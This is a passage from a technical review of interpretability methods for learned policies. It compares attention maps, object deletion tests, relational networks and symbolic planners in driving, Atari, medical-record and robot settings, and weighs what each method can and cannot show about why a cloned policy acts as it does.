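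Forcing everything through a sum can lower an agent's performance. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added attention to a standard agent without hurting its scores in six games. When they also summed over the screen, the score in *Enduro* fell from 5,094 to 1,917. They suspect that the sum loses the positions of objects, which Mott and colleagues' position codes preserve. But summing also shrank the network to about a seventh of its size, which may account for some of the drop. Nikulin and colleagues evaluated their maps against recordings of where human players looked, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

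### A cloned steering network

Two years before Mott and colleagues, Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, put attention into a policy cloned from human drivers. They used about 16 hours of driving in California, or 1.2 million frames. Their network turns each camera image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each with 64 numbers. A recurrent network then gives every cell a weight and predicts how sharply the driver turned.

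Kim and Canny multiply each cell by its weight but don't add the cells together, because they found that keeping them separate made the predictions much more accurate. This bottleneck is looser than the one in the Atari agents, because a small weight only shrinks a cell's numbers, and later layers can enlarge them again.

Attention did not make the steering less accurate. On recordings from comma.ai, the average test error was 2.54 degrees for a plain network, 2.58 for one with memory and 2.44 to 2.56 for three versions with attention. The three attention versions differed in the strength of a penalty that encourages attention to spread over the image, and their attention maps became visibly broader as the penalty increased. Three almost equally accurate clones therefore produced different maps of which parts of the image mattered, partly because of a setting that the engineers chose.

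Kim and Canny tested whether the regions highlighted in the attention maps affected the network's output. They sampled 500 points from the map, with more points where the weights were high, grouped them into blobs, and blacked out each blob in the camera image. On the comma.ai recordings 62 per cent of the blobs were spurious, and on a set of motorway recordings 58 per cent were. This directly supports the complaint that attention maps are noisy, and the evidence comes from a cloned driving policy. Kim and Canny's explanation is that attention has to pick out anything potentially relevant before the later layers can judge it. For example, it may highlight bushes in places where road signs often stand.

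Kim and Canny describe the blobs that survive the filter as those that influence the steering, but their procedure measures whether blacking out a blob makes the prediction worse, meaning further from the human driver's steering. If a shadow makes the policy steer towards the kerb, blacking out the shadow would improve the prediction, so the filter could discard the region that a crash investigator needs to see. Comparing the policy's steering before and after the blacking out, without reference to the human driver, would avoid this.

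### Attention over hospital visits

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN, an attention model for patient records, and used it to predict heart failure. Their data covered 263,683 patients and more than 14 million visits, each recorded as a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. In the usual design, a recurrent network first combines information across visits and attention then weights the results, so a high weight on a visit in March may reflect something from January. RETAIN instead turns each visit into a vector by adding up learned vectors for its codes, without any information from other visits. Its recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest and only produce weights, a number αⱼ for visit j and a list βⱼ for the entries of that visit's vector.

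This makes it possible to calculate what each code adds to the prediction:

ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ.

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if visit j includes code k and 0 otherwise, eₖ is the code's learned vector, W holds the weights of the last layer, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Apart from a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the logit. The formula includes each item's content as well as its attention weight, so an item with a high weight but a value of zero contributes nothing.

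Choi and colleagues hold α and β fixed when they interpret the result, but both depend on the whole record, so deleting one diagnosis could change the weights of every visit. A diagnosis's contribution therefore correctly describes how the model arrived at its score, but it does not predict the score for a patient without that diagnosis.

This model predicts heart failure, which is an outcome, so it does not copy doctors' decisions. Choi and colleagues also describe a version that predicts the codes for the next visit. Those codes include drugs, so this version comes close to cloning doctors' prescribing decisions.

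### Different weights, same prediction

The best-known dispute about attention concerns networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied a recurrent network that processes words in both directions, followed by one attention layer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

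Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the attention weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one negative review, the model's attention was mainly on the word "waste". Other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

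The worked example suggests how this can happen. If the lamp, the pedestrian and the sign all had a value of 1, the output would be 1 for any weights. A recurrent network that has processed the whole review can store the verdict in the vectors of many words, so it hardly matters which of those words the attention selects. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

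One exception was the medical task of recognising from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient had a code for diabetes. For patients with diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but dispute their experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly, separately for each text, bypassing the layers that normally compute them, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

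They also proposed tests, scored by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when perfect. In one test, they trained the network with equal weights for all words. On two sets of news articles it did almost as well as with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so attention could explain little there. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that handles each word by itself, to see whether the weights point to informative words.

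| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from recurrent networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. On film reviews, such a network was as accurate as the original with very different attention, which favours Jain and Wallace. But its weights were worse than useless to the simple network, so the original weights evidently contain something that the substitutes lack. (In a fourth task, on types of anaemia, the substitutes did just as well.)

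This second test shows that the learned weights mark informative words, but it does not show whether the recurrent network relies on them, which is what matters for explaining a cloned policy. An attention map that highlights the pedestrian could be an excellent guide for training a new network even if the clone brakes for the lamp. The shuffling test does examine the network itself, but when shuffling leaves the output unchanged, an engineer learns only that the weights did not matter for that prediction and still does not know which words did.

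*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments, and cites a later overview according to which the answer depends on the task. That seems right, so results for film reviews cannot settle the question for driving.

### Removing cars from the road

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) ran the test on the driving policy PlanT 2.0, an eight-layer transformer trained on 500,000 scenes to imitate a rule-based expert driver. Its input is a map, a route, a speed limit and a list of surrounding objects, so an experimenter can delete one car and leave everything else unchanged. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez deleted each object in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes, and counted it as relevant if the deletion changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres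 on average.

They then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in attention. They tried three ways to combine the weights across layers, and using only the last layer was the worst. The table gives the results for adding up all the weights. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged objects that were relevant.

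| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged | Precision, two objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

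Even these figures overstate the method's performance, because recall and precision come from different thresholds, each chosen to give the best result. When two objects were relevant, attention typically found one of them. At one junction it flagged a vehicle ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was about to cross the car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the policy's attention favours the vehicle in front because the expert it imitates sets its speed by that vehicle. But the vehicle in front is often moving fast enough not to affect the car's speed.

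The low precision is partly due to how relevance was defined. The thresholds are high because reordering the same objects can change PlanT's plan by that much, so a car with a smaller but real influence counts as irrelevant. Deleting one object at a time also misses redundant ones. Neither problem explains why attention missed half of the relevant objects in the harder scenes, since those objects had met the high thresholds.

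Earlier work had been more favourable to PlanT's attention. Its developers gave a rule-based driver only the most attended object and checked whether the driver avoided collisions. As Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, this measures whether the object is important for safe driving, not its effect on PlanT. A policy can attend to an important object without acting on it.

### Robot policies

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention maps with masking maps for a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A masking map is made by blurring random parts of the image and recording how much the action changes. They altered the background of the scene in three ways, across 1,000 episodes, and tested whether larger changes in the robot's action went with larger changes in each map. The correlations were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.78,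 0.64 and 0.72 for masking. The test favours masking somewhat, since both the masking map and the test depend on how much the action changes. Attention was still clearly informative, and a single run of the policy, which takes 0.079 seconds, produces the attention map. The masking map took 5.18 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot but fast enough for an investigation afterwards.

The way researchers prepare attention maps for publication can also strongly affect what they show. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages attention over heads, layers, 16 queries and ten steps of computation. It then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames, discards negative values and adjusts the contrast. The subtraction makes the distinctive parts of a scene easier to see, but it would also remove anything the policy attends to all the time, which could include a lamp in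 a fixed place on the dashboard.

Some researchers still treat attention maps as evidence on their own. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that its robot policy puts little attention on walls and worktops, and concludes that the policy is strongly immune to visual distractions. Changing the walls would be a better test. *VLA-Trace* (2026) combines its maps with knockout experiments, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) blocks a driving model's attention to whole inputs, such as the camera images, to see whether the planned path changes. Attention is a convenient place to intervene in such experiments, regardless of what the weights mean.

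### Weighting attention by its gradient

The most favourable recent result for attention comes from hospital records. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on networks that predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes from MIMIC-IV. One method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, so a weight counts only if changing it would change the output. Deletion tests scored each method separately on the inputs it ranked as important and those it ranked as unimportant. Gradient-weighted attention beat random rankings in all six comparisons and integrated gradients in four, and it was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. It did poorly only on a transformer that had barely learned its task.

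Raw attention weights were not among the six methods, so the result is not evidence for the usual attention map. It does suggest a way to fix the problem with the lamp in the worked example. If the attention weights can vary independently, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is that item's value. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives the lamp 0 and the pedestrian 0.73. The networks predict outcomes rather than treatments, but the method needs only a network with attention layers, so an engineer could apply it to a cloned prescriber without retraining.

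## What does reasoning over objects and their relations add?

Attention weights are hard to interpret partly because they often belong to image patches, and a patch may contain half a pedestrian and part of a van. A relational policy treats the scene as a set of entities, such as cars and pedestrians, and computes how each one affects the others. An explanation can then refer to things people recognise. For example, it can say that the car slowed because of the van ahead, and an engineer can check this by removing the van from the scene.

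Suppose the vectors e₁ to e_N describe N entities. One round of relational computation replaces each vector by

eᵢ′ = f(eᵢ, Σⱼ g(eᵢ, eⱼ)).

The function g computes what entity j contributes to entity i, and f combines the sum of these contributions with i's old vector. Twenty entities form 400 pairs, counting each entity with itself, but the network learns a single g for all of them, so what it learns about a pedestrian in front of a car applies to any pedestrian and any car. Further rounds cover longer chains of relations. After one round, the van's vector can include the pedestrian in front of it, and after two, the vector of the policy's own car can include the fact that the van is about to stop for someone.

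### From written rules to learned relations

Relational reinforcement learning, which dates from 1998, wrote such relations down in logic. In an example that Zambaldi and colleagues give, above(S, A, B) states that block A is above block B in situation S. A driving rule in the same style could be

brake(S) ← pedestrian(X), ahead(S, X),

which tells the car to brake in situation S if some pedestrian X is ahead. One rule covers every pedestrian, because X can stand for anyone, and a person can read it. But somebody has to choose the terms, and the system needs a way to tell from its sensors whether they apply. Jankovics, Garcia Ortiz and Alonso (2022), in *Efficient entity-based reinforcement learning*, add that the early methods do not scale to complex problems that need deep networks.

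Zambaldi and colleagues let a network learn the relations from pixels. Two convolutional layers turn the image into a grid, and each cell, tagged with its coordinates, counts as an entity. Attention, which the previous section described, serves as g. The network applies this attention block several times with the same weights and then computes an action. Nobody has to write rules for the network, but the rules it learns are unreadable because no part of it is labelled "unlocks".

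### Keys, locks and a gem

Zambaldi and colleagues tested the design in Box-World, a puzzle in a room of 12 by 12 pixels. The agent has to reach a gem inside a locked box. Other boxes contain keys, each of which works only once and only on a lock of its own colour. Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and opening a wrong box ends the level. An agent whose key fits two locks therefore has to work out where each would lead.

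The agents trained by reinforcement learning on levels with one to four boxes on the correct path and up to four dead-end branches. A control agent had extra convolutional layers instead of attention blocks.

| Levels solved | With attention blocks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| Correct path of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Correct path of 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
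| New pairs of key and lock | 97% | 13% |

One block was enough when the dead ends were one box long, but the agent needed more when they were three boxes long, which fits the idea that each round extends the chain. The "new" pairs had appeared in training, but only on dead-end branches, so the control agent may have learned to avoid them. That would help explain its very low score.

The benefit was much smaller in seven mini-games from *StarCraft II*, so the strongest evidence for relational computation comes from a puzzle designed to require it. The relational agent scored clearly higher than the control in one mini-game (736 against 602) and about the same in most of the others. It scored slightly lower in one (4,906 against 5,055), although Zambaldi and colleagues write that it did at least as well in every game. They also trained agents to collect minerals with two soldiers and then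 tested them with five. The best relational agent adapted better than the control, but the results varied a lot between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

### What the attention pictures establish

To see what the agent had learned, Zambaldi and colleagues plotted the attention weights of the objects on the correct path in one example level. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent's position, which may help the agent navigate.

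A key and its lock have the same colour, so a head that matched similar-looking pixels would produce the same attention pattern. The team therefore repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours, so that the agent had to learn which key opened which lock. Each key and its lock still attended to each other. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but it does not show that the agent's moves depend on those attention weights. To test that, the researchers would have had to block the attention between a key and its lock and see whether the agent went elsewhere.

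The pictures also show very little of the computation. The grid has at least 100 cells, so each head produces at least 10,000 weights per block, and the researchers selected only those of a few objects. The cells also don't correspond exactly to objects. Each covers a square of three by three pixels and overlaps its neighbours, so several cells contain the same lock.

The tests on longer levels are better evidence. An agent that had memorised sequences of up to four boxes would fail on ten, so this agent must have learned something about keys and locks that it can apply repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues object that such methods explain only single instances. That objection is valid for the pictures but applies less to these tests, which describe behaviour over many levels, although they do not explain why the agent made a particular move.

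### Planners that receive a list of objects

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar design to behaviour cloning. The expert was a rule-based program that drives in the CARLA simulator. The clone's input is a list of nearby vehicles and stretches of the route ahead, rather than an image. Each entry has six numbers, which give its position, direction, size and either speed (for a vehicle) or place in the sequence (for a stretch of route). The clone also receives the state of the traffic light. A transformer relates the entries to one another and outputs the next four points of the car's path.

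PlanT, which receives a list of objects, achieved a driving score of 81.36, compared with 76.91 for the expert and 77.47 for a convolutional network that received the same information in an image. PlanT's score varied by 6.54 points between evaluations, so this is weak evidence that lists of objects improve driving. The lists did make decisions faster, since PlanT took 11 milliseconds per decision and the convolutional network took 29.

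Renz and colleagues also ranked the vehicles by PlanT's attention weights and ran the test mentioned earlier, in which the expert sees only the top-ranked vehicle. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared the same weights with drivers' judgements in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. They showed 409 simulated clips to 188 licensed drivers, who marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they had to take over. The last column gives average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

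| Ranking | Expert's score with one visible vehicle, as % of its usual score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 29.13 | 0.630 |
| PlanT's attention | 96.82 | 0.572 |
| Effect of deleting the object | 82.83 | 0.466 |

PlanT's attention identifies important objects far better than distance does on one test and slightly worse on the other. The results differ because one test counts an object as important if the expert needs to know about it to avoid a collision, and the other if a careful person would watch it. Neither test measures which objects PlanT's own path depends on, though Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested this in PlanT's successor. The deletion scores come from two other driving networks, so they do not show that attention explains PlanT better than deletion would.

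Gupta and colleagues got their best result, 0.710, by combining deletion with imagined events, such as another car suddenly stopping or changing lanes. People mark a car that might pull out, even if the policy ignores it.

### Taking one road user away

Deleting an object tests directly whether the policy's action depends on it. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a network on real driving videos to predict whether the driver would go or stop. When it predicted a stop, they masked one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and picked the one whose removal most increased the probability of going. The table shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, at locating the object that annotators had named as the driver's reason for stopping.

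| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Deletion | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Both methods that intervene on the image beat attention alone. The target, however, is the human driver's reason, which may not be the network's.

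The method also gave each pedestrian in a group too high a score, since removing one person should not make the car go while the others are still crossing. Li and colleagues suspected that masking one pedestrian also weakened the network's response to the people beside that pedestrian. When they painted the person out of the image instead, the scores fell.

Lower scores are correct for single deletions, but they make it look as if no pedestrian matters, as with the clone that brakes for either the lamp or the pedestrian. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes the same problem for a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. Its method starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, which shows that either car alone would make the planner wait.

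Adding objects has the opposite weakness. Suppose a parked van blocks the car's lane, an oncoming car occupies the other, and the policy stops only because both are there. Adding just one of them to an empty road would not make the policy stop.

| Scene | Remove one object from the full scene | Add one object to an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Either approaching car blocks the turn | Neither seems to matter | Both matter |
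| Van and oncoming car block the road together | Both matter | Neither makes the car stop |

Using both tests would cover these two cases, but not every combination of three or more objects. Testing all combinations of 30 objects would require about a billion runs. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware, the open-source driving system they tested, takes 160 milliseconds to produce one plan. At that speed, testing a single scene would take more than five years.

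Removing many objects at once can also create scenes unlike the training data. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark every road user that might have influenced a recorded car, and on average they marked 13 per cent. The researchers then deleted the rest and ran networks that predict the car's path. The prediction error changed by 25 to 38 per cent, although the deleted road users should not have mattered. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by 0.05 metres on average, compared with 0.15 metres when they deleted the relevant ones.

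Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from emptying the scene. Roelofs and colleagues found examples suggesting that the networks use parked cars to infer where the road runs. The adding method starts from an empty road, where a cloned planner might behave just as oddly.

### Recent audits of cloned planners

An engineer who knows that an object influences the plan still has to decide whether it should. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, combine a deletion test with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter. They multiply its influence on the plan, from 0 to 1, by (1 − ρ), where ρ is high for objects that are in the car's path or about to enter it. (The full score has a further term for influence that varies with conditions such as weather.)

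They first tried this on a planner they had built to brake for roadside mailboxes. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.79. For vehicles in the car's path, the values were 0.76 and 0.78, which gives a score of about 0.17. Deletion alone could not separate the two groups, because both had strong influence. The combined score found 89 per cent of the planner's false dependencies, and 95 per cent of its flags were correct. The test suits the method well, because nearly all the false causes were off the road, where ρ is low.

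Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a network cloned from real driving, on 81 recorded moments. Road users that could physically matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as those that could not. But in some scenes, the most influential irrelevant road user moved it as much as a real cause did. The standard open-loop error would not have revealed this problem, because ignoring the irrelevant road users changed it by less than 0.1 metres. The audit deletes a road user from the network's internal list of detected objects, not from the camera images, so some of its influence remains if earlier layers have already mixed information about it into its neighbours' entries.

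*CausalDrive* builds a similar comparison into the policy. One part of the network plans how the car would proceed with no other road users, and another adjusts that path to the traffic. The difference between the two paths estimates the combined effect of the traffic but does not identify which vehicle caused it. The estimate also rests on an assumption, because the recordings do not show what the same driver would have done on an empty road. Deleting objects can also test driving models that write out their reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that removing an object changed the written reason, but that the path did not always match the new reason.

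### Shortcuts in a planner that knows about objects

An object list makes many other changes easy, because moving a car means changing two numbers. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) used such edits to look for shortcuts in PlanT's successor, which also receives pedestrians, traffic lights and construction sites. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the policy still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they deleted the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, the policy planned a path straight through the site. It had learned to react to cones, apparently without learning where an obstacle has to be to block the way.

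The policy also used the car's heading as a shortcut. Like the brake lamp, the heading reflects a decision the expert has already made. To pass an obstacle, the expert turns out of its lane only when the road is clear, so in the recordings the road is always clear once the car has begun to turn. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. Once it pointed 10 to 15 degrees to the side, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic.

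Object-level input therefore does not prevent causal misidentification, but it makes the fault easier to find. In this case, finding it did not require an attention map. The curve of planned speed against rotation also gives an engineer more information than a single deletion would, because it shows where the behaviour changes.

### What the list leaves out

On a real road, a detector has to produce the list of objects. When Renz and colleagues replaced the simulator's exact data with the output of a detector that used a camera and a laser scanner, PlanT's driving score fell from 81.36 to 57.66. Some of this loss came from the detector's lack of a rear view, since PlanT scored only 72.86 even with exact data when objects behind the car were left out. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a faithful explanation of the planner will be based on an empty road. This helps an investigator to locate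 the fault, but explaining why the detector missed the pedestrian means explaining another neural network.

The list also limits what an explanation can mention. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit roadside fences when oncoming vehicles strayed into its lane. The expert had allowed for the fences, but the clone's input did not include them. Other things are in the list, but its format describes them poorly. Jankovics and colleagues describe each object in an Atari game by its colour, position and bounding box, but a box captures little of the maze's shape in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

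Most of these explanations concern a single scene. Lusvarghi and colleagues extend theirs by training a fast model to predict how much an object at any position would change the plan, then mapping its predictions across a junction. The map shows, for example, that objects behind the car do not affect the plan. However, it covers only one junction, and it can differ from the planner because it shows the fast model's predictions, which are typically off by half a metre.

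Medicine lacks such obvious entities. A relational prescriber could treat diagnoses, drugs and test results as entities, and Zhao and colleagues' policy, described in a later section, learns a graph over such variables. But deleting an entity makes less sense in a patient's record than in a road scene. Removing the van leaves an ordinary street, but a record with the diagnosis of liver disease removed still contains the abnormal liver tests and the drugs that doctors chose because of it. In surgery, a detector can list instruments as separate objects, but tissue has no clear boundaries and changes shape as the surgeon cuts it.

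## What does a symbolic plan explain, and what must people supply first?

Removing a van from a scene can show that a car braked because of the van. People also explain actions by what comes next. For example, a surgeon puts down one instrument because the next step needs another. Symbolic planning can supply such explanations. A planner searches for a sequence of named steps that leads to the goal, using written rules about what each step requires and changes. Neural networks then carry out the steps.

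### One rule and a search

Suppose someone writes three rules for a robot that has to close and cut a tube inside a patient.

| Step | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the tube | The robot holds the clip applier | The tube is clipped |
| Change tools | The robot holds the clip applier | The robot holds the scissors and not the applier |
| Cut the tube | The robot holds the scissors, and the tube is clipped | The tube is cut |

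At the start, the tube is open and the robot holds the applier, so the robot could either clip the tube or change tools. Changing tools first leads to a dead end, because cutting requires a clipped tube and the robot no longer has the applier. So the search returns the plan "clip, change tools, cut".

The robot is changing tools because cutting requires scissors, and it doesn't cut at once because two conditions listed in the third rule don't hold yet. These explanations are faithful because the planner rejected the other orders by checking the same conditions. They also give each step a purpose, which an ordinary cloned policy does not. The plan explains the order of the steps locally, for one operation, and the rules explain it globally, for every operation.

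### Attaching a network to each step

The rule for clipping doesn't specify how to move the arm, so a neural network has to control the movement. The network starts controlling the arm when the robot holds the applier and stops once the tube is clipped. These start and end conditions connect the network to the rule. A named stretch of behaviour with a start condition and an end condition is called a subtask.

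Lyu and colleagues connect symbolic descriptions to images with a function F(s, x), which is true if description s fits image x. For a subtask that leads from s to s′, the network may start at any image where F(s, x) is true, and it stops at the first image where F(s′, x) is true. Computing F means deciding from raw sensor data whether a statement such as "the tube is clipped" is true, which researchers call symbol grounding. If F wrongly returns "true" for that statement, the robot picks up the scissors while the tube is still open.

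### Planner, controller and meta-controller

Lyu and colleagues built their system, SDRL, from three parts that learn from one another. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks. The controller, a deep network, learns to carry out each one by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the end condition. The meta-controller then judges how useful each subtask is. It starts from the controller's success rate over the last 100 attempts:

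reward for choosing subtask g in state s = −ψ if the success rate is below 0.9, and r(s, g) otherwise.

Here ψ is a large penalty and r(s, g) is normally the reward that the environment gave during the subtask. From these rewards the meta-controller learns a long-term value ρ for each subtask, and the planner adds the values up:

quality(plan) = Σᵢ ρ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

In the next round, the planner has to find a plan of higher quality than the last one. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, so the planner soon includes them. Subtasks that the controller can't learn get a low value and drop out of the plan. The loop ends when the planner can't find a better plan.

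The planner therefore selects plans for their high total value, not for reaching a goal that someone wrote down. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi that could deliver a passenger and also collect a coupon worth 10 points. Over ten tasks, they lowered the delivery reward from 50 points in steps of 5. From the eighth task on, the best policy was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy, while an earlier system with the fixed goal of delivering the passenger did not. An operator reading SDRL's plans would see that the delivery step had disappeared, but would need the learned values to understand why.

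### Seven steps to a locked door

The main experiment used the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down to a key, worth 100 points, and carry it back up to a door, worth 300. This takes more than 200 joystick actions, and a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent often scores nothing.

The rules allowed 13 subtasks, each a move between two named places with or without the key. The controller learned ten of them, and seven ended up in the final plan. Averaged over ten runs, the agent first reached the key after about 0.5 million samples and reached the full score of 400 at about 1.5 million. A comparable agent without a symbolic planner did not score 400 reliably even at 2.5 million. A person who asked what the trained agent does would get this explanation:

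1. Go from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, without the key.
2. Go from there to the lower left ladder, without the key.
3. Go from there to the key and pick it up.
4. Return to the lower left ladder with the key.
5. Go back to the lower right ladder.
6. Climb back to the middle platform.
7. Go to the right-hand door with the key.

The plan can explain behaviour that a saliency map can't. The agent starts on the platform from which it later reaches the door, but it first climbs down. The plan shows that it does this to fetch the key. The controller also learned three subtasks that the plan omits. One is going straight to the door without the key, which earns no reward.

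The plan can't explain why the agent jumped at a particular moment or fell off a ladder, because moving from one ladder to the next is a single step in the plan but takes many actions by a neural network. In one subtask that was later abandoned, the controller learned to get from the lower right ladder to a spot beside a rolling skull. Its success rate reached nine in ten, then fell back to zero. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the instability of deep Q-networks, the type of network they used. To find out what went wrong, an engineer would need the tools described in the earlier sections.

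Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and demonstrate it with learning curves and a picture of the route. They did not test whether people could use the plan to predict the agent's behaviour or find a fault. Such a test would still be useful even though the seven steps are clear, because the room has only one sensible route and a reader who knows the game could have written the list without seeing the agent.

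### What people had to supply

The list is readable because people wrote its vocabulary. Lyu and colleagues chose six locations, named them and wrote the rules for moving between them. They also assumed a perception module that can decide whether any symbolic statement is true of any image, and for this game they programmed one that finds the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms. Such a module could tell whether the player has picked up the key by checking whether a box around the player overlaps a box around the key. This works in a game that draws every object the same way each time, but in a camera image, a gripper can overlap a cup either because it is holding the cup or because it is in front of the cup.

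Prescribing would be harder still. The severity of an infection can't be detected from an outline, and doctors may disagree about it. Drugs also don't work reliably, so a rule that an antibiotic clears an infection would often be false, and a plan built on it would need constant repair.

Zhao and colleagues' complaint about strong assumptions is therefore a fair criticism of SDRL, although most of the assumptions concern the task and the sensors rather than the neural agent. Lyu and colleagues argue, however, that coarse rules are enough, that writing an accurate model is "neither necessary nor useful", and that rules carry over between problems. For example, the taxi and the treasure hunter both move between places, meet objects and use them, so the same rules can serve both if the names are changed.

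The results support part of this. The rules for *Montezuma's Revenge* permitted three subtasks that the controller never learned, and the loop discarded them without anyone correcting the rules. But the loop can only remove steps, so if the rules had omitted the lower left ladder, training could not have added it. The experiments did not test SDRL with missing or wrong rules, and the paper does not report how long the rules took to write. The correction also relies on trial and error with a reward, so a cloned policy that starts from bad rules needs another way to repair them, or a way to learn the rules from the demonstrations.

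### Learning the symbols from demonstrations

Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, try the second option. A simulated robot arm learns from demonstrations of three tasks: building a bridge from blocks, pouring tea and putting the cups on a tray, and painting blocks and putting them in a box. The system derives its own symbols, so nobody has to define "on the tray" for it. It finds relations between objects that stay constant for a while, such as a cup's position relative to a tray, and groups similar values. Each group becomes a candidate symbol, which is true when the relation's value is close to that group.

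The system then chooses among the candidates by maximising

(number of stages in the demonstrations) − α × (number of rules).

More symbols divide a demonstration into more and shorter stages, which are easier for a network to copy. They also increase the number of rules, which the setting α limits. The one constraint is that the planner must not find a shorter plan than the one in the demonstration. A plan that skips a demonstrated step is a sign that a symbol is missing. For example, without a symbol for an open lid, the planner would plan to put blocks into a closed box without opening it first.

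The system learns rules by comparing the moments before and after each change. One learned rule applies when the gripper is closed and at the lid, and the lid is on the box and not beside it. Its effect is that the lid is beside the box and no longer on it. For each rule, the system trains a network by ordinary behaviour cloning on the matching parts of the demonstrations, and shows it only the objects involved in the rule's effects. The result is a behaviour-cloned policy guided by a symbolic plan, so the approach does not depend on reinforcement learning.

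Keller and colleagues trained the system on 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations and repeated each experiment ten times. With 300 demonstrations, it had a high success rate in all three tasks, including in tests with more objects than in training. A version that used a neural network instead of a planner to choose the next skill failed when the goals were new or there were more objects. Both versions used the same kind of lower-level skills, so the comparison suggests that planning itself helps.

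The learned symbols come without names. Keller and colleagues named one "cup on tray" after overlaying images of all the states in which it was true. They could name every symbol this way, which is encouraging, but they had designed the tasks and knew what to expect.

Learning the rules also brings back the brake-lamp problem. A rule's conditions are whatever was true every time the change happened in the demonstrations. If a red block had always been beside the box when someone opened the lid, the red block would become a condition for opening it, and the planner would not open the lid without one. Such a mistake is much easier to spot in a written rule than in 153,600 switches or a saliency map. The method also assumes that each kind of change has only one set of conditions. If a door opened with either a key or a lever, the rule would keep only the conditions common to both cases, so it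 would include neither the key nor the lever.

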